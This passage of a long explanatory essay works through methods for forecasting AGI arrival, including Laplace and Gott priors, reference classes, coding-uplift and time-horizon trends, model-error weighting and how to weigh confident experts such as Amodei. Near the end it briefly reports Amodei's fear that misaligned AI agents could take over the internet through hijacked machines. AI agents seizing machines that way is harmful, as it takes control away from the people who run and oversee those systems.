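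Shulman's result is so much higher than Laplace's because he claims to know an upper limit. Davidson's formula has none, so it always leaves some probability of a very long wait. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, criticise a related method that estimates the computing power AGI needs from the human brain. They consider its assumptions far more tenuous than those behind asteroid forecasts. Evolution is an even rougher guide to the computing power needed, because somebody would have to design a simulated world in which evolution doesn't stall, and the shortcuts that make the simulation feasible might remove whatever made the real process work.

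A critic can also accept the limits but deny that computing power is the input that matters. Shulman's argument works only if everything AGI requires is growing quickly. If AGI still needs several deep ideas about intelligence, each building on the one before, more chips will do little to speed up their discovery. Extra researchers may not help much either if most are refining the same methods. On this view, calendar years are a better unit than doublings of computing power.

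Shulman argued in the same interview that AI systems able to do a researcher's job could be copied and run at 10 or 100 times human speed, so research effort would grow with computing power. This is a good answer for the period after AI can produce the difficult ideas, but it doesn't show that AI will get that far. The critic is right about that gap, but it only justifies dividing one's belief between the two units, because nobody has shown that new ideas are the only thing in short supply.

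### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a method that needs no *p*. His 1993 paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, starts from the idea that we are probably not observing things at a special moment. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critical paper by the physicist Carlton Caves, sets out the reasoning. If something lasts for a total time *T* and we observe it at a moment that isn't special, that moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in *T*.

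Gott's method treats today as a random moment in the wait for AGI, which has lasted 70 years so far. The wait will end within ten more years only if today falls in its last eighth, which has a 1 in 8 chance, or 12.5%. In general, after *n* years of waiting, the chance that the wait ends within *m* more is *m*/(*n* + *m*). Laplace's rule gives almost the same answer, 12% with years as trials and 120/961, or 12.49%, with months, and it approaches Gott's answer as the trials get shorter. Gott's method therefore still depends on a choice of *p*, because it matches Laplace's rule with very short trials, and that rule gives the first trial a 50% chance however short it is.

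Gott usually gave ranges. With 95% probability, the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a species about 200,000 years old, this means a total lifespan of roughly 0.2 million to 8 million years. For AGI, it means a further wait of between 1.8 and 2,730 years, a range too wide to be of much use to the official.

Gott's *Space Longevity* reports a test of the method on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, the day his first paper on it appeared. The 95% range had been right for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided. This shows that the method can work on average over a large mixed group observed on an arbitrary date, but not that it suits a particular member whose circumstances we know.

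The main objection to Gott's rule is that it ignores what we already know about how long things last. Before we know how old something is, a random moment has a 1 in 8 chance of falling in its last eighth. Once we know its age, we also have to consider which total lengths were plausible to begin with. The rule gives an 80-year-old man a 50% chance of living another 80 years, and we reject that because we know how long people live. It can also err in the other direction. In Davidson's example, it gives a month-old building even odds of being demolished within another month, although most buildings last for decades. He thinks the rule is approximately right only for things that have already lasted much longer than we expected. The absence of AGI meets that condition for someone who expected AGI by 1970, but not for someone who always thought it would take three centuries.

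Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that Gott assumes without justification that the human race will end. The equivalent mistake for AGI is to assume that it will arrive. They also show that some versions of the argument conflict with the ordinary way of updating probabilities on evidence.

Finally, the official isn't asking at a random moment. One commenter on the *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that far more people are interested in the arrival date now than in the 1960s. If their number keeps growing exponentially until AGI arrives, half of the people who ask before then will ask during the last doubling. That would make an early arrival more likely than Gott's rule implies. "Nothing special about now" is therefore a poor assumption, but interest can also surge and fade without any result, so we can't infer from its growth what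 assumption to use instead.

### Disputes over reference classes

Davidson's *p* depends on which past cases he considered comparable, and other people prefer different ones. Alexander borrows the term "reference class tennis" for the resulting arguments. One side argues that humanity has made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and survived them all, so the base rate of extinction by invention is about 0%. The other replies that a more intelligent species has succeeded its ancestors about a dozen times and wiped them out every time, so the rate is about 100%. Choosing between them requires an argument that one class resembles AI more closely, which is as hard to make as any other forecast.

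His example concerns danger, but people dispute arrival dates in the same way. One common reference class is past predictions about AI. Researchers have predicted human-level machines since the 1950s, and their failures might suggest that AGI is always further off than it looks. But Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* (2021) cites an Open Philanthropy study which found that this hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people commonly exaggerate it. The formula's 70 failures already include the years in which those predictions failed, so lowering the probability for them again would count them twice. The failed predictions are still a reason to trust today's predictors less.

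Another class is large changes in economic growth. Davidson gets his limit of 1/130 a year by counting only two such transformations so far, agriculture and industry. But growth also sped up over the long run. Shulman attributes this to a feedback loop in which better technology supported more people, who then invented more technology. Karnofsky cites a projection that extends this acceleration to growth of more than 30% a year between 2043 and 2065. The same history therefore makes a transformation this century look either unlikely or expected, depending on whether we count past events or extend the growth trend.

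Narayanan and Kapoor extend their doubts about extinction forecasts to forecasts of whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI. They find that none of the reference classes people have tried, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, is relevant to that question. They accept that lacking a reference class is a matter of degree. Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, belonged to several useful classes, including failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI is much further from any precedent.

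Critics are right that none of these reference classes can produce a number as trustworthy as an insurer's, and this matters when such numbers are used to justify policy, which is their main concern. But the time that scientific fields took to reach ambitious goals is still some evidence about AGI, even if a reasonable person could estimate a probability of 1/100 or 1/1000 from it. An adviser can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a class, because any probability she gives, whether 1% or 30%, implies some view about how long technologies like this take.

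### The range that remains

The table applies the methods to the next five and ten years, starting from the end of 2026. The rows for doublings assume 20 doublings so far and one every two years from now on. The last row assumes that AGI is possible and that the scale-up covers half of the remaining orders of magnitude in ten years, at a steady pace. All rows are about AGI, while the official asked about a doubling of technological progress, but these methods are too coarse to distinguish the two.

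| Method | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years, *p* = 1/1000 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Years, *p* = 1/300 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Years, *p* = 1/100 | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Laplace (years, *p* = 1/2) | 6.6% | 12% |
| Gott | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| Doublings, *p* = 1/86 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Doublings, *p* = 1/2 | 11% | 19% |
| Even spread over computing power | 25% | 50% |

No ambitious research project should be given a 50% chance of success in its first trial, so both rows with a *p* of 1/2 and Gott's row deserve little weight. Without them, the five-year figures still range from 0.5% to 25%. Most of this spread comes from different assumptions about how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it and whether it mainly requires computing power. For forecasters who count computing power, the assumed upper limit and the forecast of future spending matter almost as much.

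The adviser can reasonably divide her belief among the methods. If she gives a weight of one third to the even spread over computing power and two thirds to the method based on years, with a *p* of 1/300, her prior probability of the transition within five years is about 9%. The evidence doesn't determine those weights, so she should tell the official what they are.

Her actual forecast was 30%. To move from 9% to 30%, she needs evidence from current AI that favours arrival within five years by about 4 to 1. From 1.3% she would need about 32 to 1, and from 25% only about 1.3 to 1. If her prior already includes the rapid growth of computing power, she can't count that growth again when she turns to recent trends.

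## Updating on trends and models, and allowing for the model being wrong

The adviser needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 to 1 to move from her starting 9% to 30%. Much of the evidence people offer her comes from trend extrapolation. A forecaster measures how fast something has been changing, assumes it will continue in the same way, and calculates when it will reach a level that matters. The arithmetic is short, and most of the disagreement is about what to measure and which level matters.

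### A forecast from coding uplift

On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a forecast of this kind by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead. It gives dates for the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI. The dates assume that only technical limits slow development.

The authors prefer to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. At an uplift of 2x, an engineer finishes in one hour what would take two hours without AI. Since 1x means no help, they track the excess over 1 and assume it doubles at regular intervals.

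Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. In general, if *u* is the present uplift, *U* the uplift at the milestone and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

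The table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians (2x, 5 months, 20x) | 4.2 | 21 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | 34 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Uplift of 32x at the milestone | 5.0 | 25 |

The group's full model is more elaborate but gives similar results. It estimates what share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. The current uplift and its growth rate determine how quickly that share rises. The model then projects effective compute forward, including how much AI speeds up research, until AI can do all coding tasks.

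### The evidence for the three inputs

The present uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound, because an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks these figures are too low because people were less likely to take part if they expected AI to help them. In February, METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay, to reduce this problem.

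At the high end, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an average uplift of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7x from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covered all AI research work and so probably understates the effect on coding alone. His estimate of 2x is a judgement between these figures.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether the staff survey measured a definite quantity, since respondents may have reported a general impression that didn't depend much on the wording. It recommends a third-party survey of people who understand the different meanings of "uplift". Kwa (2026) tries to avoid self-reports by starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argues that standard economic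 models then imply an uplift of more than 2x for researchers, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

The doubling time also comes mainly from uplift reported by Anthropic's staff. It went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess over 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos Preview, the model they were using by then, was unusually far ahead of the company's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. The authors accept that employees probably exaggerate, but exaggerating the excess by a constant factor wouldn't change its growth rate. A bigger problem is that the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference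 to Lifland and Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

A survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May suggests the doubling time could be much longer. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The excess over 1 doubled about every 7 months in the first year, but on their forecast the next doubling would take about 20 months. If coding uplift grew that slowly, the Automated Coder would be seven years away. However, the value of a person's work isn't the same as coding speed, and METR's staff, who know how badly people judge such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

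The authors' model gives a threshold of 32x, which they lowered to 20x because AI can do coding tasks in less efficient ways than the model assumes. One reader of the update objected that no speed-up of human coders shows that AI could work without them. Simple arithmetic supports him. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, uplift would be 20x, but a company that dismissed those people would finish nothing. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI eventually learns every coding task. That is plausible, but the uplift figures don't establish when it will happen.

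### Why the group moved away from task length

The group's earlier model used time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR pays professionals to do software tasks, fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI can work alone.

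METR's latest results continue the trend. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

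Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the authors doubt that any finite number is right. Starting from 40 hours, the same trend would reach a working month in about 8 months, a working year in 20 months and a working century in 44 months. Raising the uplift threshold from 20x to 40x delays the forecast by only 5 months.

People disagree about whether the time-horizon trend will speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working century in 26 months instead of 44, and would become infinite after 36 months. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than an accelerating curve of this kind, but past data can't settle what will happen once AI does much of the research.

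Time horizons are still easier to measure than uplift, but they have become less precise as models have improved. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range is 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could establish its upper limit. METR's November tasks address this, but they also exposed a different weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

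In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own work to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark trends imply tasks 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by about a year and a half if both measures grew equally fast. Naam's more serious claim is that the length of real tasks AI can complete is growing much more slowly than the benchmark figure. His OpenAI comparison covers June to October, too short a period to establish a new trend. But if the slower growth continues, forecasts based on benchmark time horizons will be far too early.

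### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, asked about all such forecasts, "which trend do we extrapolate?" No benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate. Extrapolating labour's share of the American economy would put full automation a century or more away. He thought people with short timelines were extrapolating how impressive AI seems, but nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do most remote jobs.

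Erdil himself preferred to extrapolate revenue, especially that of the chipmaker Nvidia. He estimated that remote work worldwide pays about $20 trillion a year and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. Assuming steady exponential growth, the answer was seven or eight years. Assuming growth by a constant amount each quarter, which matched the figures since early 2023, it was centuries, which he rejected as too pessimistic. He settled on a median of about 20 years because fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s but at most twice more in real terms after 2000.

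A reader of his essay replied that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, and that a trend is a poor guide without an explanation of why it should continue. The forecast also depends on which company's revenue is used. The AI Futures Project fits its revenue forecast to the leading AI developer, and Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Two forecasters who both use revenue can therefore get very different dates, which supports Erdil's objection.

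The August update addresses part of it. An Automated Coder is a narrower target than the automation of all remote work, and it is closely related to coding uplift. Erdil could accept the 2028 date and still expect most remote jobs to last until the 2040s. He disagrees with the group mainly about what automated coding would lead to. He expected shortages of computing power and real-world data to hold research back, and he doubted that algorithmic progress would speed up much until AI had automated much of the economy. He gave only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for a few months without a large increase in computing power.

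Newer evidence goes against part of this view. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That means AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

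This is well short of tenfold, and METR's estimate has weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Still, Erdil expected no substantial acceleration at this stage, but METR probably found one.

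The same report suggests that Kokotajlo's 2x was too low by October, at least for Anthropic. Coding is only part of AI research, so a 1.7x speedup in overall progress probably requires a larger one in coding. If coding uplift was 4x by then, a 5-month doubling time would bring the Automated Coder forward to November 2027. Anthropic's staff reported being 12 times as productive, but METR considered those informal polls very weak evidence. The polls took little effort to answer, and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

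The AI Futures Project updated its forecast again after METR's report, so the August forecast is no longer its latest, though the August method is easier to check than most. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten but, unlike the group, put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Allowing for a flawed model

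A model's probability is correct only if the model is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, applies this point to the risk that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the chance was minute. The paper points out that their figure was the probability of disaster if their argument was correct, while the public needed a probability that allowed for a mistake in the argument.

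An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves something out, or because someone miscalculated. The paper's example of an incomplete model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8.

Let *e* be the probability of model error, meaning that the model or argument is itself wrong. The fallback credence is the probability one would give if the model were thrown out. By the ordinary rules of probability, the forecast should be

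P = (1 − *e*) × P(model) + *e* × P(fallback).

Suppose an argument puts the risk of a collider causing a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the risk is one in ten thousand. The case where the argument is right then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong adds about one in ten million. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the calculation more precise would be pointless. The risk if the argument is wrong is still only one in ten thousand, because a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't show that the collider is dangerous.

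The formula has a gentler effect on forecasts nearer the middle of the scale. Halstead's version of the AI Futures model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. An *e* of 20%, with fallbacks of 20% and 40%, reproduces his changes:

- by January 2030, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%
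- by January 2035, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

These values of *e* and the fallbacks are only an illustration, since Halstead didn't publish any. Other combinations produce the same forecast.

| Model error *e* | Fallback by January 2030 | Fallback by January 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 23% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| One third | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

Someone who reads only the 60% and 80% therefore can't tell whether Halstead slightly doubts the model and would be very sceptical of an early date without it, or seriously doubts the model but would expect an early date anyway. If a forecaster also publishes *e* and the fallback, others can disagree with one and keep the other.

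The illustration also shows how a missed date should affect trust in the model. The model gave a 30% chance that no Automated Coder would exist in January 2030, and the fallback gave 80%. If none exists then, the probability that the model is wrong rises from 20% to 40%. The model alone would then give a 67% chance of arrival in the next five years, while Halstead's adjusted figures give 50%.

Halstead noted that the model could be too fast if AI's judgement and its willingness to do what people intend improve more slowly than its technical skill, because uplift would then grow more slowly. METR's results on open-ended tasks make this more credible. He also listed reasons the model might be too slow, including early evidence that AI was already close to human experts at choosing research directions. Doubts about a model can therefore move a forecast earlier or later.

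The best guide to *e* is how often similar models have turned out to be wrong. An earlier model gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly stronger milestone. Lifland adjusted it to 2030, and by August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. The group has since found that its newer model wrongly treated current progress as if AI weren't already contributing to it, which would have made the forecast for the Automated Coder too early. METR also corrected an error in its time-horizon calculations in March. These cases suggest that an *e* of 1% or 2% is too low, but there are too few of them to distinguish 15% from 40%. Lifland now makes a smaller allowance for model error than before because he and his colleagues have tested the new model more thoroughly.

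### Whether three agreeing methods are independent

The AI Futures Project ran its model three times, each time using a different measure to set the level of AI needed for an Automated Coder: coding uplift, revenue or time horizons. All three runs gave similar dates. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give, and he took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

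How much more confident he should be depends on whether the methods could have been wrong in different ways. Suppose each method has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 18 months. If the errors are unrelated, averaging three methods reduces the typical error to 18/√3, or about 10 months. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the result is

18 × √((1 + 2*r*)/3).

With *r* at 0.8, that is nearly 17 months, so the second and third methods add almost nothing.

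The errors probably have a lot in common. All three methods use the same projections of computing power and algorithmic progress, and the same people chose the threshold of uplift, revenue or task length that would count as an Automated Coder. Those thresholds are guesses about a situation nobody has observed, so an author who already expects a date around 2028 could easily find a threshold more plausible if it gives a similar date. Kokotajlo had already moved his median to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, and the simple uplift calculation in August gave almost the same answer.

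The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw what the simplified uplift model predicted before he set his uplift figures. Kokotajlo also found support in the group's comparison of real events with its *AI 2027* scenario, but the same people wrote the scenario. The agreement between the methods shows that the forecast doesn't depend on a peculiarity of time horizons, but it is much weaker evidence for the assumptions that all the methods share.

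A simpler model by Kwa has a similar limitation. It has only eight parameters and predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Because Kwa based it on the AI Futures model, comparing the two can show whether the original's complexity matters but can't test the ideas they share. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders challenge the core assumptions of influential AI models, as they would in climate science or economics, and compare predictions with outcomes as they arrive. A useful first test of the three methods would be to have separate teams set the inputs for each one without seeing the others' answers.

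The adviser has to extrapolate further than the AI Futures Project, from coding to worldwide technological progress, so she should allow for more model error. Suppose her own trend model, after accounting for possible slowdowns, gives transformative AI a 44% chance within five years. If she sets *e* at 40% and would return to her starting 9% if the model is wrong, her forecast is 0.6 × 44% + 0.4 × 9% = 30%. Averaging the two forecasts, rather than multiplying her prior odds by the evidence from the model, avoids counting the growth of computing power twice. A colleague with the same model and fallback, but an *e* of 5%, would tell the official 42%.

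## Disagreeing with a confident expert

The official will also hear from people who are much surer than the adviser. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in an Anthropic statement after an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". At the other extreme, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below 1 in 1,000, and perhaps below 1 in 10,000, in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

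The adviser's estimate of 30% differs from both forecasts. She can reject them without being sure that either will turn out badly, but only if she and the official distinguish between several claims.

### Four claims that people confuse

Suppose an expert gives a 95% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030, and the official doubts it. The discussion that follows could be about any of these claims:

- The expert's prediction is false, and AGI won't arrive by 2030.
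- The expert's confidence is unjustified, because the evidence doesn't support 95%.
- The official is not confident that the expert is wrong.
- The official is confident that the expert is right.

What happens by 2030 will determine whether the prediction is false, but whether 95% is justified depends on the evidence available now. The official could therefore be right to call it unjustified even if AGI arrives in 2029. The last two claims describe the official's own credence. People may think he is promising that AGI isn't coming when he says 95% is too high, or that he expects it when he says he can't rule it out.

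An expert who gives a probability near 50% can still be overconfident if the evidence for it is thin. For example, someone who gives a village football team a 55% chance of winning the national cup is badly overconfident.

### What is left when an argument fails

Suppose the official is 90% sure that the expert's argument fails. If it holds, he accepts the expert's 95%. If it fails, he returns to his fallback credence of 20%. The formula for model error then gives

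0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 20% = 27.5%.

He is 90% sure that the argument for an early date doesn't work, but its failure isn't a good reason to expect a late one, and he is only 72.5% sure that AGI won't arrive by 2030. Someone who mixes up these two figures will give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, which would be correct only if the chance were about 0.6% when the argument fails.

Now suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 1% chance by 2030, and the official is again 90% sure that the sceptic's argument fails. The same steps give 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 18%. The official has rejected both experts' forecasts, so his answers depend mostly on his 20% fallback estimate.

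| Fallback credence | After the expert who says 95% | After the sceptic who says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 27.5% | 18% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 45% |

An official who distrusts the experts this much should therefore choose his fallback as carefully as he assesses the arguments he rejects. He can also take an expert seriously without being persuaded. If his fallback were 20% and he gave the first expert's argument a 40% chance of being sound, he would reach even odds while still thinking the argument probably fails.

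The failure of an argument can sometimes lower the estimate you fall back on too. If well-informed people have looked for years for a way to get from current AI to AGI and their best proposals don't work, that is some evidence that AGI is far away. Bouchard goes much further. Because people who describe short routes to AGI had given no good answers to objections, Bouchard concluded that those routes are impossible. But even if every published route fails, AGI could arrive by one that nobody has described, as inventions often do.

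### The expert's word as evidence

The official may not be able to judge the argument at all. He can still treat the expert's forecast as a piece of evidence and ask how much more likely the expert would be to make it if AGI really were coming by 2030. Suppose the expert would say "by 2030" with 60% probability if that were true and with 20% probability if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3. An official who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to odds of 3 to 9, which is 25%. (This is an alternative to weighing the argument with the earlier formula. Doing both would count the same expert twice.)

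Some people find a confident forecast absurd and end up thinking the event less likely than before they heard it. To go from 10% to 2%, the official needs a likelihood ratio of 0.18, which means the expert would have to be more than five times as likely to forecast AGI by 2030 if it were not coming by then than if it were. That might be true of a swindler, but it's a strange thing to believe about an expert who merely seems too sure of himself. If the official has studied the argument and found a new obstacle to AGI, that obstacle, rather than the expert's forecast, can justify a lower number.

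### Amodei's dated forecasts

Amodei has made enough forecasts to give the official some idea of how reliable they are. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord, quotes his January 2025 forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would "most likely" arrive in 2026 or 2027. A year later, according to Semafor, he argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial podría cambiar tu empleo en solo tres años* (2026) reports that in February he gave a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years, and thought it could come in one to three. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to AI's general abilities, held for only another year or two.

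These statements are somewhat inconsistent. If "almost certainly" means 95%, Amodei went from 95% by the end of 2030 to 90% by early 2036, a lower probability for a later date. People speak loosely in interviews, so the difference may mean little, but the official shouldn't quote 95% by 2030 as Amodei's current view. The date he considers likely has also moved by about a year, to 2027 or 2028.

In Patel's interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that AI had progressed about as he expected, give or take a year or two. An error of that size would hardly matter in a twenty-year forecast, but it is as wide as the window he named in January 2025. That window still has a year to run, and he has since become more worried about the pace of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster"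 since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the first prediction after a little more than seven months. It read the forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and estimated that AI wrote about half of the code the company's staff merged. Some teams had reached 90%, but most hadn't. Amodei had called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that he meant many teams, not all of them.

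The forecast turned out to be only slightly late. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast a year after Amodei made it. Its author had expected to laugh at the prediction, but now thought AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code, at Anthropic and elsewhere.

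The Redwood Research author had predicted that Amodei's forecast would fail, and estimated that he gained a little over one bit of credit relative to Amodei when it did. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. For example, if Amodei's words implied a 65% chance of success within six months and a doubter gave 15%, the failure favours the doubter by 0.85 to 0.35, or about 2.4 to 1. This should lower the official's trust in Amodei's dates somewhat, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will become as capable as he expects. It is also much easier to measure whether AI is writing code than whether it amounts to a "country of geniuses".

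Redwood Research was more troubled by how Amodei described the result than by the missed forecast. It recommends giving little weight to his offhand remarks, especially when he has a reason to mislead. But it believes the specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. An official can use different likelihood ratios for different statements by the same person.

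### Whether incentives make his word worthless

Many sceptics would give Amodei's forecasts no weight, because a company that needs investors will say its technology is about to change the world whether or not it is. On this view, the forecasts have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they carry no information.

The financial incentive is large. Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'* reports that Amodei predicted in a video for investors that several major diseases would end in less than a decade. The video came out in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares. The company planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise between $56 billion and $63 billion.

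Even so, the ratio is exactly 1 only if Amodei would be just as likely to make the forecast if AGI were far off as if it were near. If the chances were 95% with AGI near and 90% with AGI far off, the ratio would be 1.06, and the official would go from 10% to 10.5%. The forecast would then be almost no evidence either way, which gives the official no reason to drop from 10% to 2%.

An incentive could push the ratio below 1 if struggling companies exaggerate more than successful ones. Suppose a company would have a 90% chance of forecasting AGI soon if its research had stalled, but only a 60% chance if AGI were near, because it might then prefer secrecy. The official's estimate would fall from 10% to 7%. To get down to 2%, he would have to think that a company close to AGI would make that forecast only about 17% of the time.

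Some of what Amodei has said and done is hard to explain as salesmanship. He told Patel that in 2017, before Anthropic existed, he wrote down his main hypothesis, that computing power, data and training time matter far more than clever techniques. In September 2026 he called for AI companies to slow down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported in November that Anthropic had delayed training, which sets a company back far more than making a forecast does.

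A critic can reply that warnings also advertise a product's power, and that AI regulation might benefit a company already in the lead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. The delay makes it more likely that he believes what he says, but sincere experts are often wrong, and many of his employees joined because they found his view plausible.

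Investment in AI companies is also weak evidence for the forecasts. Investors lose money if the companies can't deliver, so their willingness to invest might show that informed outsiders take the forecasts seriously. But investors have funded bubbles before, many don't understand the technology, and an AI company could be an excellent investment without ever building AGI.

The more important question for the adviser is what Amodei knows that she hasn't already counted. Her trend model includes the growth of computing power, AI's progress in coding and METR's report on Anthropic's internal data. That leaves mostly his experience with unreleased models. If she thinks this justifies a likelihood ratio of 1.2, her 30% becomes 34%. Reducing her allowance for model error from 40% to 30% would change her forecast by about the same amount, so she can reasonably stay at 30%.

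### Narrow dates and long deadlines

Denying that AGI will arrive in a particular year or two takes much less knowledge than denying that it will arrive within twenty years. Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. To be 95% sure that it won't arrive in the next two years, she must put that chance at about 2.5%, which makes her median arrival date 27 years away. To be 95% sure about the next twenty years, she must put it at about 0.26%, which makes her median 270 years away.

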